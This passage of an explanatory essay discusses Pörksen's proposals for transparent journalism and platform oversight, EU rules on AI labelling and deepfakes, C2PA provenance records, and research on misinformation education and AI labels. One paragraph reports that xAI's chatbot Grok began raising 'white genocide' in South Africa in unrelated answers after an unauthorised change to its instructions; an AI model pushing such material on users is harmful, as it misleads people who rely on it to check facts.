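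Later trials suggest that this depends on what people learn. Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Hoes gave some 3,900 Americans tips that promoted reliable news, tips that encouraged scepticism, or both. The tips on recognising reliable news also helped people tell true from false, and raised their trust in traditional media. In the trial most relevant to a school subject, Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues tested a four-month course on health misinformation with 13,500 pupils in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. The pupils became better at telling true from false. The effect was still there four months later, extended to political claims the course had not covered, and reached the pupils' parents. None of these trials was about deepfakes, but they show that a sustained course can teach pupils to tell true from false, and that a teacher should spend as much time on why a good report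 deserves belief as on how a forger works.

### A journalism that explains itself

The second part of the plan is what Pörksen calls dialogic journalism. The audience would help choose topics and sometimes help with the research. Newsrooms would hire more women, people from immigrant families and people without degrees, and appoint ombudspeople to represent their readers.

Pörksen's most relevant idea for AI is "gatereporting", a word Hanne Detel coined and he uses more broadly than she does. It means that a newsroom not only chooses what to publish, which is gatekeeping, but also discloses its criteria and sources wherever possible, publishes raw material, admits mistakes and repeatedly explains how it checked its facts. A newsroom with a disputed video would report who filmed it, who else was present and what remained unclear. That gives readers who can't examine the file a reason to accept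 it. But it also gives forgers some idea of which checks they have to pass, and the need to protect some sources limits what a newsroom can disclose.

Pörksen's latest criticism of journalists is that they concentrate dangerously on the negative and so unintentionally side with the enemies of democracy. He made it in *Gefährliche Konzentration auf das Negative*, Frank's interview with him in the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* in August 2026. The criticism would apply just as well if generative AI did not exist. The reasoning is plausible, since people who mostly read about failure may come to believe those who say the whole system has failed. But it is hard to reconcile with his demand that journalists expose every real abuse of power, unless the aim is to keep coverage in proportion. The criticism can also apply to coverage of AI. A newspaper that reports every deepfake and never mentions the thousands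 of genuine recordings it has verified gives its readers a distorted idea of how common fakes are.

### Platforms and their council

Pörksen thinks it is a mistake to treat companies such as Facebook, Google and X as publishers with editorial responsibility for every post, because this gives them the authority to judge what individuals say and so increases the power it was meant to limit. He also rejects treating them as neutral carriers, since their algorithms make editorial decisions all the time, mostly out of sight. He wants the companies to disclose how they filter and delete content and to let the public influence those decisions, with a law to force them if necessary. They would have to write detailed codes of ethics and defend them before a platform council modelled on the German Press Council, a self-regulating body that hears complaints and can reprimand a newspaper but cannot fine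 it.

A reprimand is a weak tool against someone like Musk. In the ZDF interview, Pörksen warned that Musk's control of digital infrastructure, media power and political influence threatened the separation of powers, and he spoke of a possible "oligarchy of entrepreneurs". He said that the public sphere must not become private property, but that no institution was strong enough to prevent it. In the podcast he had said that a single disinformation tweet reached 1.2 billion views. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted the same number of views, but for 50 of Musk's posts combined.

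The warning was about ownership, and AI became relevant to it only later. In March 2025 Musk's AI company xAI took over X, where users now often ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. Two months later Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The company that ranks the posts now also supplies a tool for checking them, which makes a stronger case for Pörksen's argument than he had in 2024.

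Some of what he asked for is already law. The EU's Digital Services Act, which he told ZDF pointed in the right direction, requires platforms to disclose the main criteria they use to recommend posts and to give reasons when they remove one. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for breaking the Act's transparency rules. Pörksen had said Musk could afford to lose three to five million dollars a day on the platform, so the fine equals four to seven weeks of such losses.

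Pörksen admitted in 2022 that nobody had a tested way to severely curb hate speech and false reports while protecting free expression. Lafont explains why this is difficult. Private companies are poor guardians of public debate, but a state regulator risks censorship, and neither agencies nor courts could give every user a fair hearing on the enormous number of posts that platforms remove each day. She suggests citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people examine the arguments on an issue, discard the manipulative ones and pass on the result. This would relieve individuals of some of the checking that everyone would have to do in an editorial society.

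### Labels and records of origin

Pörksen demands transparency about how platforms select content. The EU's AI Act also requires transparency about the content itself. Companies that offer generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it as synthetic. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose this to the audience. They must also disclose when AI wrote a text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception is close to Pörksen's view that responsible checking matters more than the tool.

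These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, too late for the 2025 election. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than most people do. It covers objects, places and events as well as people, but only if they resemble existing ones. The duty to disclose might therefore not apply to a picture of a family that never existed.

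Labels have side effects. Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines labelled "AI-generated" to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated those headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. A label may also fail to protect people who accept it, as the experiments with the deepfake confession showed.

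A hostile forger will not add a mark, and may use a model whose marks are easy to remove. Records of origin are therefore designed to identify genuine material instead. Under the industry standard C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and any changes made to it. A newsroom could use this to show that its video is the one its reporter filmed. The signature does not prove that the filmed scene was real, so a staged video like the one from Leipzig could carry a valid record. Many platforms also strip this data from uploaded files, and a screenshot does not preserve it. Most phones still in use create no such record, so the lack of one is not evidence against a witness's video.
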